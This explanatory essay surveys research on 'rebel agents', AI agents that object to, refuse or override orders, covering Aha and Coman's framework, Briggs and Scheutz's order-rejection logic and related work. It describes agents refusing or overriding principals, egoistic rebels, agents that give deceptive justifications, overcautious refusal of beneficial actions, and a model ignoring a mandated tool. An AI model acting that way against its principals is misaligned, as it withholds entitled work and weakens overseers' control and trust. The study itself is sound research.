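# Types of AI rebellion: triggers, targets and forms of expression

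## What a rebel agent is

*Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*, by Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, describes two hypothetical robots that refuse a task. The first is a humanoid robot helping a person carry a large, heavy object. It senses an obstacle behind the person and refuses to go any further until the path is safe. The second is a hotel robot that refuses to fetch luggage because the person asking is trying to steal from the guests. Most onlookers would accept either robot's reason once they heard it.

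In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, defines a rebel agent as an AI agent that can object to or reject the goals other agents assign to it, or the courses of action that go with those goals. The definition also covers an agent that can challenge the general attitudes or behaviour of others. The agent that a rebel opposes is called the interactor, and it can be human or artificial. An interactor need not outrank the rebel, so it can be a teammate as well as a commander or an operator.

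The definition covers two kinds of conduct. The carrying robot objects to something it has to do itself, while a robot that warns a colleague about a skipped step in a procedure has no order to refuse and objects to what the colleague is doing. A robot that has never objected to anything is also a rebel agent if it could object, because the definition describes a capacity. Aha and Coman write that external and internal conditions determine whether the capacity ever shows, and that a rebel agent is not normally in a state of rebellion. It usually cooperates with the interactor, and the two share some or all of their goals.

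A cooperative agent usually refuses because it and the person have different information. For example, a robot may have detected an obstacle that the person has not. Aha and Coman trace most rebellions to such differences, and they count subjective information, such as an agent's own motivation or its record of how its teammates have coped with past tasks, as well as objective information.

Aha and Coman use "rebellion" as an umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal, the rejection of tasks and similar attitudes, though they concede that some readers will find the word too strong. The definition does not require violence or an intelligence equal or superior to a human's, as in the robot uprisings of science fiction. One of their examples is a smart hand-held tool that physically resists a movement that would violate the job's specification.

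They assume that a rebel agent will explain itself and negotiate where it can. They borrow the negotiation writer William Ury's phrase "positive no", which means a refusal that protects something the refuser values. This describes the rebels they would like to see built, but an agent that refused without explanation would still fit the definition.

### Goals, plans and goal reasoning

Most of this work belongs to symbolic AI, which represents the world in explicit statements and rules. A goal in symbolic AI is a description of a state that the agent should bring about. In the classical planning problem, as Aha (2018) describes it in *Goal Reasoning*, a planner receives an initial state, a goal state and a model of the available actions. It must then produce a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal state. Nothing monitors the plan while it runs,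 and the agent cannot change the goal. A classical planner may fail to find a plan, but it can hardly object to its goal, because it has no means of preferring a different one.

Goal reasoning lifts that restriction. Aha defines it as the process by which agents continually reason about the goals they are pursuing, which may lead them to change those goals. People do this all day: they put a task aside when a supervisor calls, or give up on something that has become impossible. In a formalism that Aha takes from Michael Cox, a function β receives the current state *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g′*, which may be the old one or a new one:

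β(*s*, *g*) → *g′*

For a classical planner, β would return *g* every time.

Goal reasoning is worth the added complexity only when the operator is sometimes out of reach and the designers cannot feasibly specify in advance a goal for every situation the agent could meet. An operator who is always available can redirect the agent whenever something changes. If the designers can write a complete function from states to goals, the agent only has to look up its goal.

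Aha's example is the unmanned underwater vehicle, which may be out of contact for weeks among fishing nets, mines and currents. His group has controlled such vehicles with goal-driven autonomy, a simple form of goal reasoning. For each action in the plan, the planner also produces an expectation of what the world should look like afterwards. The agent then detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes, explains the discrepancy, formulates a new goal and chooses among its current goals.

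Suppose the vehicle's goal is to survey a strip of seabed. After its third action, it should be 300 metres along the strip according to the plan, but the navigation data place it at 40 metres. A strong current or a net around the propeller might explain this discrepancy. The propeller is turning too slowly for the power it draws, so the agent chooses the net as the explanation. It formulates a new goal, to get free of the net, and manages the two goals by selecting the new one and keeping the survey pending. It then passes the new goal to the planner, which produces a new plan with new expectations. Goal-driven autonomy specifies the order of these steps but leaves open which algorithms carry them out.

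The vehicle is not rebelling, because its operator wants the survey and a vehicle stuck in a net cannot deliver one. The same loop can produce rebellion when the agent has its own motivation and checks its goal, its plan and the observed state against that motivation as well as its expectations. In the last step, it may then choose its own goal over the one it was ordered to pursue.

Still, changing goals is different from rebelling, and Aha and Coman ask the field to study rebellion as a separate process that designers can combine with goal reasoning. The underwater vehicle changes its goal but opposes no one. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, describe an agent that rebels without changing its goal. Their simulated drones fly to destinations that a user picks and must keep out of hazardous "red zones". When the next move would take a drone into a red zone, one version of the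 agent replaces that move and carries on towards the same destination. *R-HTN* calls this agent rebellious because it does not act as the user expected.

### From game characters to a general framework

The term "rebel agent" began in video games. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit it to a 2014 workshop paper by Coman and Muñoz-Avila, who wanted non-player characters, which are controlled by software, to respond more sensibly to a player's commands. In their example, a player orders a character to steal an item, but the character's alignment is "lawful good", a personality label from the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. If the character simply obeys, it is no longer lawful or good, and the player notices. In the 2014 proposal, a drama manager, a component that oversees the story, assessed whether a command conflicted with a character's motivations. The purpose was to make characters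 believable, as Amos-Binks and colleagues also report, and safety became a concern later.

Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila developed the idea in 2015, still within goal reasoning, which Aha and Coman call a limiting context. The 2017 paper gives a definition that applies to any AI agent, whatever its internal design, and sets out a framework of the types, stages and causes of rebellion. Aha and Coman knew of no earlier general framework, though they found several existing systems that fitted theirs under other names. One was Briggs and Scheutz's process for letting robots refuse a task, for instance when the task was unsafe or the person giving it had no authority to do so.

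Coman and Aha (2018) published the fullest statement a year later, in *AI Rebel Agents*. They keep the definition almost unchanged, so rebel agents can oppose goals or plans assigned to them, or the attitudes or behaviour of other agents. The list of purposes now includes the correct execution of tasks and support for diverse points of view. They also introduce "counternarrative intelligence", an agent's ability to produce and use alternative accounts that express or justify its rebellion, whether sincerely or deceptively. This changes the tone, because the 2017 paper set out to cast rebel agents as protagonists, and that is harder to do with a rebel that lies about its reasons.

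In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) compare the 2018 concept of rebel agents with their own proposal for a robot that could do the work of a guide dog. They read the concept as broad enough to include unintentional disobedience, as when a robot misunderstands a command, and egoistic rebels, whose motives may be unrelated or opposed to the interests of the person they serve. Their own subject, intelligent disobedience, is narrower, covering only cases where a robot overrides an order because obeying would defeat the purposes or endanger the safety of the person who gave it. They treat it as a special kind of rebellion because a guide-dog robot that pursued interests opposed to its handler's would be useless. Five years later, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms. *Rebellion and Disobedience in AI*, a 2025 workshop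 at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, covered when and how a robot should rebel or disobey.

### The seven Cara scenarios

Aha and Coman introduce their categories through seven episodes in the life of a woman called Cara, and the numbers below follow theirs.

1. Cara, a small child and visibly angry, says "no" to a request from her parents. The purpose is the development of a personal identity, although she does not know it.
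2. In a high-school film project she argues with the director about how to deliver her lines. The purpose is a believable character.
3. At college she takes part in a version of Solomon Asch's line experiment, a classic test of conformity in which the rest of the group agrees on a wrong answer about the length of some lines. She does not go along with them. The purpose is to say what she believes to be true.
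4. Early in her career, her company offers her a new position. She says she would prefer not to take it, because she does not expect to learn from it. The purpose is self-actualisation, the fulfilment of her own potential.
5. Now an established engineer, she refuses to go on with a project unless her supervisor postpones the release, so that the team can fix a flaw that could endanger users' lives. The purpose is ethics and safety.
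6. She refuses a task because she believes it would put too much strain on collaborators she has known for years. The purpose is team solidarity.
7. She leads a protest campaign for a social group to which she feels she belongs and whose rights, she believes, a more powerful group fails to uphold. The purpose is social justice.

Aha and Coman then suppose that the name stands for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent" and that Cara is a machine. Some of the episodes carry over easily. The actor in scenario 2 becomes a game character at odds with its drama manager, and the engineer in scenario 5 corresponds to robots that refuse unsafe tasks. Scenario 4 is at least conceivable for a machine that keeps learning throughout its working life and objects to a task that would teach it nothing or make poor use of its strengths.

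They have more trouble with scenario 7, granting that an AI agent protesting on behalf of its own oppressed group could be problematic. They suggest that the agent might side with a human minority instead. They only ask of scenario 1 what identity development would mean for a machine. They also acknowledge that all seven scenarios assume a machine with human-like social relationships, and that forms of rebellion with no human model deserve study too.

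The scenarios are invented to illustrate the range of the concept, and they show the rebel in a favourable light. Cara has a defensible purpose in all of them, even at the age of two, but the definition does not require one. An agent that refuses a good order because of a faulty sensor reading is also a rebel agent, and so is one that refuses for a bad reason and hides it.

Aha and Coman classify rebellions along the first three dimensions in the table below. Mirsky and Stone attribute the other two to the 2018 article.

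| Dimension | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Does the agent show its rebellion openly? | Explicit or implicit |
| Focus | Whose behaviour is at issue? | Inward-oriented (the agent's own) or outward-oriented (the interactor's) |
| Initiation | Who starts the exchange? | Reactive (the interactor) or proactive (the agent) |
| Design intentionality | Did the designers mean the agent to be able to rebel? | Intentional or unintentional |
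| Motive | Whose interests does the rebellion serve? | Altruistic (others') or egoistic (the agent's own) |

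## When non-compliance counts as rebellion

An order can go unfulfilled for many reasons, and the person who gave it often cannot tell which. Suppose someone tells a household robot to bring a sandwich from the kitchen, and the robot does not bring one.

1. *Malfunction.* A drive motor burns out in the hallway and the robot stops.
2. *Inability.* The robot reaches the kitchen and finds no food there.
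3. *Misunderstanding.* The speech recogniser turns "sandwich" into "sandals", and the robot comes back with a pair of shoes.
4. *Constraint-following.* The robot's route planner leaves out wet floors. Someone has just mopped the kitchen, so the planner finds no route and the robot stays where it is.
5. *Refusal.* The robot has a record that its owner must fast before an operation the next morning. It works out that a sandwich would break the fast, tells the owner, and does not fetch one.

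Only the fifth robot rejects the order. It understood the order and could have carried it out, but chose not to because of what the order would lead to. The other four would have brought the sandwich if not for a problem with the motor, fridge, microphone or floor.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also set malfunction aside and study only deliberate non-compliance. Their examples, however, include a robot that "refuses" to bring a sandwich because its battery is empty, and another that does so because the house has no food. "Refuses" is an odd word for either case, and their own analysis treats these robots differently from the rest because the machine has no real choice and the user has nothing to override. Such a robot should give the user an account, meaning a trace of what it tried and what happened, whereas a robot that declines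 for safety or ethical reasons should give a justification.

Aha and Coman also seem to exclude inability from rebellion. Briggs and Scheutz's procedure for rejecting orders checks whether the robot knows how to do the task and is physically able to, and then whether the timing, its social role and the relevant norms allow it. When Aha and Coman cite this procedure as an existing case of rebellion, they mention only the last three. They may just have been abbreviating, but a robot that rejects a task because it doesn't know how to do it is hardly protesting.

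*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, a rule about what an agent must or must not do. An agent that breaks a norm without knowing it exists is not disobeying. The paper also distinguishes an excuse, which is an argument that the agent could not help the violation, from a justification, which is a reason not to punish a violation the agent chose. The burnt-out motor, the empty kitchen and the misheard word are excuses. The robot that protects the fast has no excuse and needs a justification. The wet-floor robot is harder to classify. "My software does not allow it" sounds like an excuse, but the designers presumably had a reason for the rule, and that reason would serve as a justification.

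Non-compliance can count as rebellion even without a good justification. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues give the example of a man who has already had two beers and asks his robot for another. The robot's battery is low, so it goes to charge instead, and the man may be too drunk to notice. They find no justification for this but still count it as disobedience. It is also rebellion under the definition of a rebel agent.

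### Design intentionality

In Coman and Aha's 2018 framework, design intentionality concerns what the designers intended. It is separate from whether the agent itself acts intentionally, though the similar wording makes the two easy to confuse.

The designers of the fasting robot may have written a rule that tells it to refuse requests for food before an operation, in which case the rebellion is intentional by design. Or they may have given it a general goal of protecting its owner's health and access to a medical calendar, without considering that it might then refuse an order. In that case, the rebellion is unintentional by design. In both cases, the robot refuses the order because of the fast.

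So the framework can count an agent as a rebel even if nobody designed it to rebel. Mirsky and Stone interpret it as also including robots that misunderstand a command. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, is more cautious, arguing that an agent with no autonomy cannot disobey intentionally but may misinterpret an instruction and act in a way that "seems rebellious to an external observer". Mirsky refers to Coman and Aha for examples, and also describes a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor as "perceived disobedience".

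If the framework covers such cases, the robot with the burnt-out motor and the robot with the sandals are both unintentional rebels. That is hard to reconcile with Coman and Aha's definition, in which a rebel opposes a goal, a plan or another agent's conduct. The robot with the sandals opposes nothing, since it is carrying out the order as it interpreted it. The term "unintentional rebellion" is more useful for agents that do reject an order, but in a way their designers did not foresee.

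### Only those who can obey

In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) defend a strict use of the word "disobedience". They warn that discussions of robots that "disobey" risk a "potentially hazardous conflation" of true disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform. The premises below reconstruct their argument.

1. People often use "disobey" figuratively of machines, as when someone complains that a printer will not do as it is told. Other uses of the word imply that the machine is an agent in a deeper sense.
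2. True disobedience is something that an agent commits through an action.
3. Such an action presupposes some understanding of the instruction or command that it violates.
4. A machine can fail to conform to a command without any understanding of it.
5. Therefore non-conforming behaviour is not enough for true disobedience.

The burnt-out motor is enough to establish the fourth premise, so the argument depends mostly on the third, which ordinary usage supports. A guest who enters a room without knowing that the host has forbidden it breaks the host's rule, but few people would say that the guest disobeyed. A robot that switches off its receiver so that no order can reach it is a harder case, because it seems to be evading its operator even though it never learns what the order was. The premise still holds because it requires only *some* understanding, and this robot at least represents that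 an order may be coming.

The paper's title follows from the same premise, because an agent must understand an order to obey or disobey it. Other researchers have adopted this requirement. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models disobedience with game theory, holds that an agent must be able to understand and obey orders before it can override some of them. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues write that the machine must in some sense be "aware" that someone is asking it to do something, whereas a simpler machine would react directly to the input.

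How much an AI needs to understand depends on the kind of disobedience. A "lawful good" game character needs only to recognise that following an order would mean stealing. For Mirsky, intelligent disobedience also requires understanding the plan behind the order. In Mirsky's example, a handler asks a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route eventually leads to a crossing that the handler cannot safely navigate, so the robot proposes a different route now. To do this, it has to infer the handler's destination and intended route.

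Using the word "rebellion" loosely can do harm. A supervisor who mistakes a fault for a refusal will try to overrule a robot that needs repair. Mistaking a refusal for a fault is probably worse, because the supervisor may disable the check that detected a danger.

Using the term "rebellion" loosely can also shift blame. *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back*, a commentary from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that talk of AI "going rogue" lets a developer disclaim responsibility for misprogramming a tool. It attributes AI's mistakes to coding errors or a lack of rules for writing code. This is too simple for language models, which learn most of their behaviour from data, so there may be no faulty line of code. The worry about responsibility still applies, because somebody chose the data and released the model.

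Language models also provide a current test of the word "rebellion". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) covers automatic ways to detect failures in AI agents' records of their work. In one example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) requires the model to use a calculator tool, but the model does a simple sum in its own text. The paper suggests that the model may be implicitly treating the tool call as unnecessary and saving time or text, and notes that the behaviour can look like a feature when the sum is right.

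It is hard to tell from the record whether this is disobedience in Arnold and colleagues' sense. A model that can restate the calculator rule on request can generally understand it, but the rule may have played no part in producing this answer, in which case "oversight" would be a better word. Developers also often mix binding rules with advice in system prompts, and a model that departs from advice has not disobeyed anyone. *Willful Disobedience* therefore recommends policies that explicitly separate mandatory constraints from optional guidance.

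### The "merely programmed" objection

There is a further objection to calling a robot's refusal rebellion, even when the robot understands the order perfectly. If its developers programmed it to refuse certain orders, then on this view it is obeying the developers when it refuses one, not rebelling.

Mirsky replies that disobedience in these cases concerns the AI's interaction with its user, not with its developers. To the user, the refusal is genuine disobedience, however the developers implemented it.

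The reply is right that a single act can obey one party and disobey another. A soldier who refuses a criminal order because the law requires it is obeying the law and disobeying an officer. A refusal can also be disobedience even if it was trained. A guide dog learns from a trainer to stay put when a car is coming, but it still disobeys the handler who says "forward". The objection is right that the robot does what its developers arranged, but the robot can still be disobeying the person who gave the order.

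In Quartz's *To avoid disaster, we must teach robots to disobey us*, Scheutz concludes that robots "must be able to disobey in order to obey". He wants them to have representations of laws, moral norms and even etiquette so that they can check whether an instructed action would violate any of these.

Mirsky's reply leaves much unexplained. An overloaded lift that will not move frustrates the passenger who pressed the button, just as the factory arm with the faulty motor frustrates its user. If the user's perspective settled the matter, both machines would be disobedient. But Mirsky calls the arm's disobedience merely "perceived", so something about the machine must matter too, and Mirsky does not specify what. Arnold and colleagues' requirement of understanding would fill this gap.

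The reply also fails to cover some of Mirsky's own examples. In one, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence around its working area to carry explosive materials away from a fire. The people who designed or installed the robot may well have set that limit, and no user need have given it an order. If its developers programmed this exception, the objection applies again, since there may be no user for the robot to disobey. The objection is much weaker where rebellion is unintentional by design. Nobody told the health-minded robot to turn down sandwiches, so its refusal does not carry out a developer's instruction, although the developers may still be responsible for it.

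### What deliberation has to add

The wet-floor robot, which is still unclassified, resembles the drones in *R-HTN*. These drones detour around red zones because of a built-in directive. The directive is a function δ that returns "true" for any state inside a red zone. Before each move *a* from state *s*, the drone computes the resulting state *a*(*s*). If δ(*a*(*s*)) is true, the drone instead takes the permitted move that leaves it closest to its destination.

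In the paper's conclusions, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues concede that "avoid red zones" can be "compiled away" as a safety constraint, and that the drone then needs no deliberation beyond satisfying the constraint. To compile the rule away, a programmer would build it into the list of available moves:

*A*(*s*) = { *a* : *a* is possible in *s*, and δ(*a*(*s*)) is false }

An ordinary planner that chooses only from *A*(*s*) would make much the same detours without a separate rebellion mechanism. The user in this scenario is also supposed to keep the drones out of red zones, so a drone that flies around one does what the user wants, even though it departs from the path the user expected.

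The same paper applies the mechanism to a game in which a player sends a character to collect gold. If a monster is standing on the gold, the character abandons the task. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe this as rebellion in keeping with a cowardly personality. Here the order does go unfulfilled. But if the programmer compiled the rule into the list of moves, the planner would report the gold as unreachable, and an observer would call this inability. The character would behave the same on the screen, so the classification would depend on where the programmer had put the rule.

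Muñoz-Avila and colleagues contrast this with a drone that concludes it *must* cross a red zone to avoid a crash, which they write would be rebellious behaviour. The drone would have to choose between two conflicting considerations. An *R-HTN* agent cannot do this with its directives, because it takes them as inputs and does not reason about them. If it violates two at once, it picks one arbitrarily to respond to. The imagined drone would defy its designers by breaking their rule, but its user would probably be delighted.

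Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues describe this as the difference between a constraint, which an agent cannot violate, and a norm, which it can. They add that designers can write constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), a later paper by the *R-HTN* team, switches from constraints to norms. In its simulated rescues, a vehicle may enter a hazardous area, but it then violates a norm and loses time.

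One version of the vehicle has orders to rescue a victim called John, but on the way it turns aside for another victim, Sheila, and John's deadline passes. The rule behind the detour hardly takes the order into account, even though the detour looks like a clear rebellion because the vehicle could have saved John. The rule compares only the present state with the state in which Sheila is aboard, so the delay's effect on John counts only if he would die before the vehicle picked her up. Another version, which does take its order into account, checks whether the detour would make John's rescue impossible, finds that it would, and drives on to John.

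Mirsky describes agency as a deliberation process that can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances, rather than just a set of restrictions. This is too weak a test of rebellion, because the *R-HTN* drone also takes a different path whenever the red zones move. A better test keeps the surroundings fixed and varies the order. Suppose the owner asks for an asthma inhaler instead of a sandwich. The wet-floor robot still stays where it is, because the order doesn't affect its route planning. A robot that weighed the order against the risk of slipping might stay put for the sandwich but cross the floor for the inhaler. A programmer could in principle compile this robot's behaviour into a table too, but the table would have to list orders and their importance as well as floors.

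Some machines fall in between. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues describe a design that rejects every request in a predefined set, such as tasks that require private information or requests from a person named Michael. They call it "deliberately non-compliant", although it deliberates very little. Its refusal depends on the order, or at least on who gave it, but not on what the order is for, so it would refuse Michael an inhaler just as it would refuse him a sandwich. Aha and Coman would probably count this machine as a rebel, since one trigger they consider is a single line of code that starts a rebellion when a "discontent" score exceeds five. Intelligent disobedience requires more, because a machine that ignores the purpose of an order cannot tell when obeying would defeat that purpose.

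Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues also argue that it is meaningless to let machines refuse unless they can give considered reasons. Reasons are good evidence of deliberation, particularly when they differ from one order to the next, but they are not proof, because a programmer can attach a stock reason to every item on a fixed list of orders to refuse. An agent may also weigh an order carefully and refuse it without giving reasons.

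*The Technology of Outrage* (2024), which is about bias in AI, also requires a rationale, but extends the idea of rebellion to a system that rebels against itself. The system's first level ranks options by the statistics of its training data, and its second level checks them against norms and standards of fairness. The system does plenty of evaluation, but there is no interactor. It is refusing an order if somebody ordered the option that fails the check, and otherwise is only correcting its own first answer.

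## Triggers: orders that are unsafe, wrong or not binding

A robot that rejects some orders needs a way of deciding which ones. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a procedure for this at Tufts University and ran it on a Nao, a humanoid robot about two feet tall. They start from what linguists call felicity conditions, the circumstances that determine whether someone can and should do what another person asks. For an order to do X, they list five:

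1. *Knowledge.* Does the robot know how to do X?
2. *Capacity.* Is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
3. *Goal priority and timing.* Can it do X right now?
4. *Social role and obligation.* Does its social role oblige it to do X?
5. *Normative permissibility.* Would doing X violate any normative principle?

Aha and Coman classify the procedure as non-compliance, their term for rejecting a request to adjust one's own behaviour.

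### The checks and the replies

When a person speaks, the program runs the four checks below in order and stops as soon as one fails. It does not work down the list above.

| Check | Where the program looks | Reply on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an order for the robot? | The implied meaning of the sentence | None, as there is no order to reject |
| Does the robot know how to do it? | Its stored scripts and plans | "Sorry, I do not know how to do that" |
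| Should it adopt the goal? | Its beliefs about obligation and permissibility | An explanation drawn from the belief that blocked the goal, such as "But, it is unsafe" |
| Did the goal fail once the robot took it up? | The status of the goal | The recorded reason for the failure or, if there is none, "Sorry, I cannot do that" |

If the order passes every check, the robot replies "Okay". Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for blocked goals by hand and hoped to replace them with something more general.

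The program checks knowledge separately and obligation and permissibility together, but the robot would discover a physical incapacity only by trying and failing. Priority and timing hardly figure. The program looks for a goal with a priority attached, but none of the published formulas sets that priority. This may be why Mirsky says the procedure considers competing goals, which is true of the list of conditions, while Slavkovik and colleagues object that it ignores the robot's own schedule, which is true of the program.

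The sequence of the checks also affects the reason the robot gives. It checks whether it knows how to do a task before it considers harm, so if someone orders it to do something terrible it has never learned to do, it apologises for not knowing how. It doesn't mention the harm, and the speaker might offer to teach it the task.

### From an order to a goal

Authority and safety both belong to the check on whether to adopt the goal. Briggs and Scheutz write its rules in logical notation, where α is the robot, β is the person giving the order and φ is the goal. The symbols ∧, ∨, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The adoption rule is:

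obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the second condition would be redundant, because an obligation to do something already excludes permission not to do it. Here, an obligation is only a reason to act, and a permission can cancel it.

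An obligation comes from a social role, and one role is enough:

obl₁(α, β, φ) ∨ … ∨ oblₙ(α, β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

Briggs and Scheutz define two roles for the human, supervisor and administrator:

want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₁(α, β, φ)

want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl₂(α, β, φ)

The robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, unless the goal is on a reserved list. Only an administrator's wish creates an obligation to pursue a goal on that list. A stranger has neither role, so a stranger's order creates no obligation and the robot does not adopt the goal.

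Permission to refuse comes from two further rules, in which α can be any agent, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some":

∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)

A goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot itself, and every agent has permission not to pursue an unsafe goal. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say “No”*, Scheutz writes that a robot given a possibly harmful order is "allowed to not perform it". This permission is weaker than a ban, so an agent with goals of its own could pursue a dangerous one without breaking any of these rules.

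The rules also make the robot act as though it has no permission to refuse whenever it cannot derive one. Ackerman remarks in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that an action is therefore acceptable as long as the robot does not know it is dangerous.

### The ledge and the wall

In the main demonstration, the Nao stands on a desk. A person tells it to sit down and then stand up, and it does both. The person then tells it to walk forward, towards the edge. The robot has no beliefs about danger yet, so it adopts the goal. But its walking script turns on the sonar sensors, which detect nothing to stand on ahead. The goal fails, and the robot records the belief ahead(noSupport) and replies that it cannot walk forward because there is no support ahead.

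The person repeats the order. The robot now has a relevant belief, and one more rule applies:

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))) ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))

If there is no support ahead and the robot knows of no exception, moving forward one metre could harm it. The goal is therefore unsafe and the robot has permission not to pursue it, so the adoption rule no longer produces the goal. The robot replies, "But, it is unsafe." This sounds similar to its first refusal, but then the robot had adopted the goal and failed, whereas now it declines to adopt it.

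Then the person says, "I will catch you." The robot replies "Okay", and at the next order it walks off the desk into the person's arms. There is still no support ahead, and the person still has authority, but the promise defeats the premise that there is no exception. Without that premise, the robot cannot conclude that walking could harm it, so it has no permission to refuse and the obligation stands. Briggs and Scheutz do not explain why the walking script's own sonar check, which stopped the robot at the first attempt, does not stop it at the last.

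In another demonstration, a robot called Shafer refuses to walk into a wall of stacked objects because "there is an obstacle ahead". According to Gephardt Daily's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’*, the person explains that the obstacle is "not solid", and Shafer walks forward and knocks the wall over. Briggs and Scheutz publish no rule for this case. If it follows the pattern of the ledge rule, "not solid" is an exception, as the promise was. A programmer could also have written the rule to apply only to *solid* obstacles, and the new fact would then defeat the premise that a solid obstacle is ahead.

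The logic does not represent one difference between the two facts. The robot could test "not solid", which corrects its view of the wall as it is now, by pushing gently, but "I will catch you" is a promise about the future that it can test only by falling.

A robot called Dempster illustrates the authority rules. When a person orders it to turn off its obstacle detection, it replies, "You are not authorized to do that" (quoted in Armbrecht 2015). Turning off a safety system is presumably on the reserved list, so the supervisor rule creates no obligation. The administrator rule creates none either, because this person is not an administrator. Explaining that the wall is not solid would not change the robot's answer. The Next Web's *These defiant robots are learning to reject human orders* (2015) describes another video in which an authorised person gives the same order. The administrator rule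 then obliges the robot to comply.

### Danger, wrongdoing and authority

Briggs and Scheutz give safety and authority their own formulas, but not ethics. They meant permissibility to cover ethical principles in general, yet they formalise only the one about harm. Other researchers also combine these triggers. Aha and Coman list "ethics and safety" as a single motivating factor, their term for what drives a rebellion. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an order, ask about it or refuse it. The system's "unsafe" class contains both orders that break a safety rule and orders from people with no right to give them.

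An example by Briggs and Scheutz in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* helps to pull the three triggers apart. An elderly woman dozes off on a park bench, and a passing prankster orders her care robot to go and buy him a pizza. The robot has two grounds for refusing, because the prankster has no authority over it and because the woman would be alone and vulnerable. Small changes to the story isolate each trigger:

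- A nurse sits down beside the woman. Nobody is in danger any more, but the prankster still has no authority.
- The woman wakes up and orders the pizza herself, although she is too unwell to stay there alone. She has authority, but the order is dangerous.
- The woman, now perfectly well, tells the robot to take a pizza from the family on the next bench while they are looking the other way. She has authority and nobody is in danger, but the order is to steal.

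Each objection also needs a different answer. The nurse's arrival removes the danger, but it would not give the prankster authority. Nothing he could truthfully say about the pizza would either, because the order has to come from someone with a claim on the robot. Taking the pizza is theft unless the family agrees to give it up. Under the formulas, authority affects whether the robot has an obligation, while danger affects whether it has permission to refuse. A supervisor who replies "I'm in charge" to a robot that has refused an order because of a dangerous ledge therefore does not change the robot's reasoning.

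In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2022) keep the five conditions and the four checks, but broaden what obligation and permissibility cover. In two of their three examples of robots that get their obligations wrong, one robot follows a stranger who stops it in the street and asks it to, and a care home robot follows a resident to her room at her request when its job is to stay in the common area. The care home robot does have obligations to the resident, but not for this task at this time. The supervisor rule cannot express that limit, because it covers everything a supervisor wants except the reserved goals.

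Their third robot works for a contractor who asks for one more plank for the floor. It goes outside and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Briggs and colleagues treat this as a mistake about obligation too, though it fits permissibility better, because the contractor has authority, the goal is harmless and only the robot's method is wrong. A check of the goal alone would miss the problem, so the robot has to check its plan as well.

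Briggs and colleagues' permissibility check covers harm to people and certain animals, and needless damage to property, the environment or the robot. They argue that such checks put the standards of an organisation or of society above the speaker's intentions. A robot that refuses an order to walk off a cliff alerts the speaker if the order was a mistake, and protects its owners if the order was malicious. They also want the robot to estimate how much blame the speaker deserves, for instance by considering whether the speaker knew that the order broke a norm, and to phrase its refusal accordingly. They say existing methods of moral reasoning cannot yet assess blame or the seriousness of a violation well enough.

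Slavkovik and colleagues consider which refusals a person should be able to override. They would allow no override when a task endangers the machine's surroundings, including people nearby, because bystanders cannot consent to the risk as an operator can. A user could override a refusal that protects only the user, and in an emergency could also make the machine risk damage to itself. They would also let users override ethical and legal objections, because they see even autonomous machines as tools that extend a person's will. The user would have to understand which norm the machine is about to violate, argue the point with the machine and accept liability.

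Letting users override ethical objections is hard to reconcile with the argument about bystanders. In one of the same paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails to a database of users. The recipients have not consented either, and the sender's acceptance of liability does not make them any safer.

### Goals with good and bad effects

The rule that any possible harm makes a goal unsafe works for the ledge, where walking forward achieves nothing of value, but it works badly when an action does good as well as harm. Suppose a doctor tells a hospital robot to inject adrenaline into a patient with a severe allergic reaction. The injection will probably save the patient's life, but it could disturb the heart's rhythm. The robot's reasoning has no premise about the patient's survival, and the possible harm is enough to make the goal unsafe. The robot therefore has permission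 not to pursue the goal and does not adopt it.

The formulas also leave out how likely or how serious the harm is. Almost any action could harm someone, so a robot with rules covering every risk would refuse nearly everything. The Nao obeys "Stand up" only because it has no rule about losing its balance on a desk. However, Briggs and Scheutz present the rule as the one principle their example needs, and they call the demonstrations proofs of concept.

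Adding exceptions does not solve the problem. An exception removes the conclusion that harm is possible, as "I will catch you" does. The doctor cannot truthfully say that the injection carries no risk, but can say that the risk is worth taking. The formulas have no term for that judgment or for the patient's consent.

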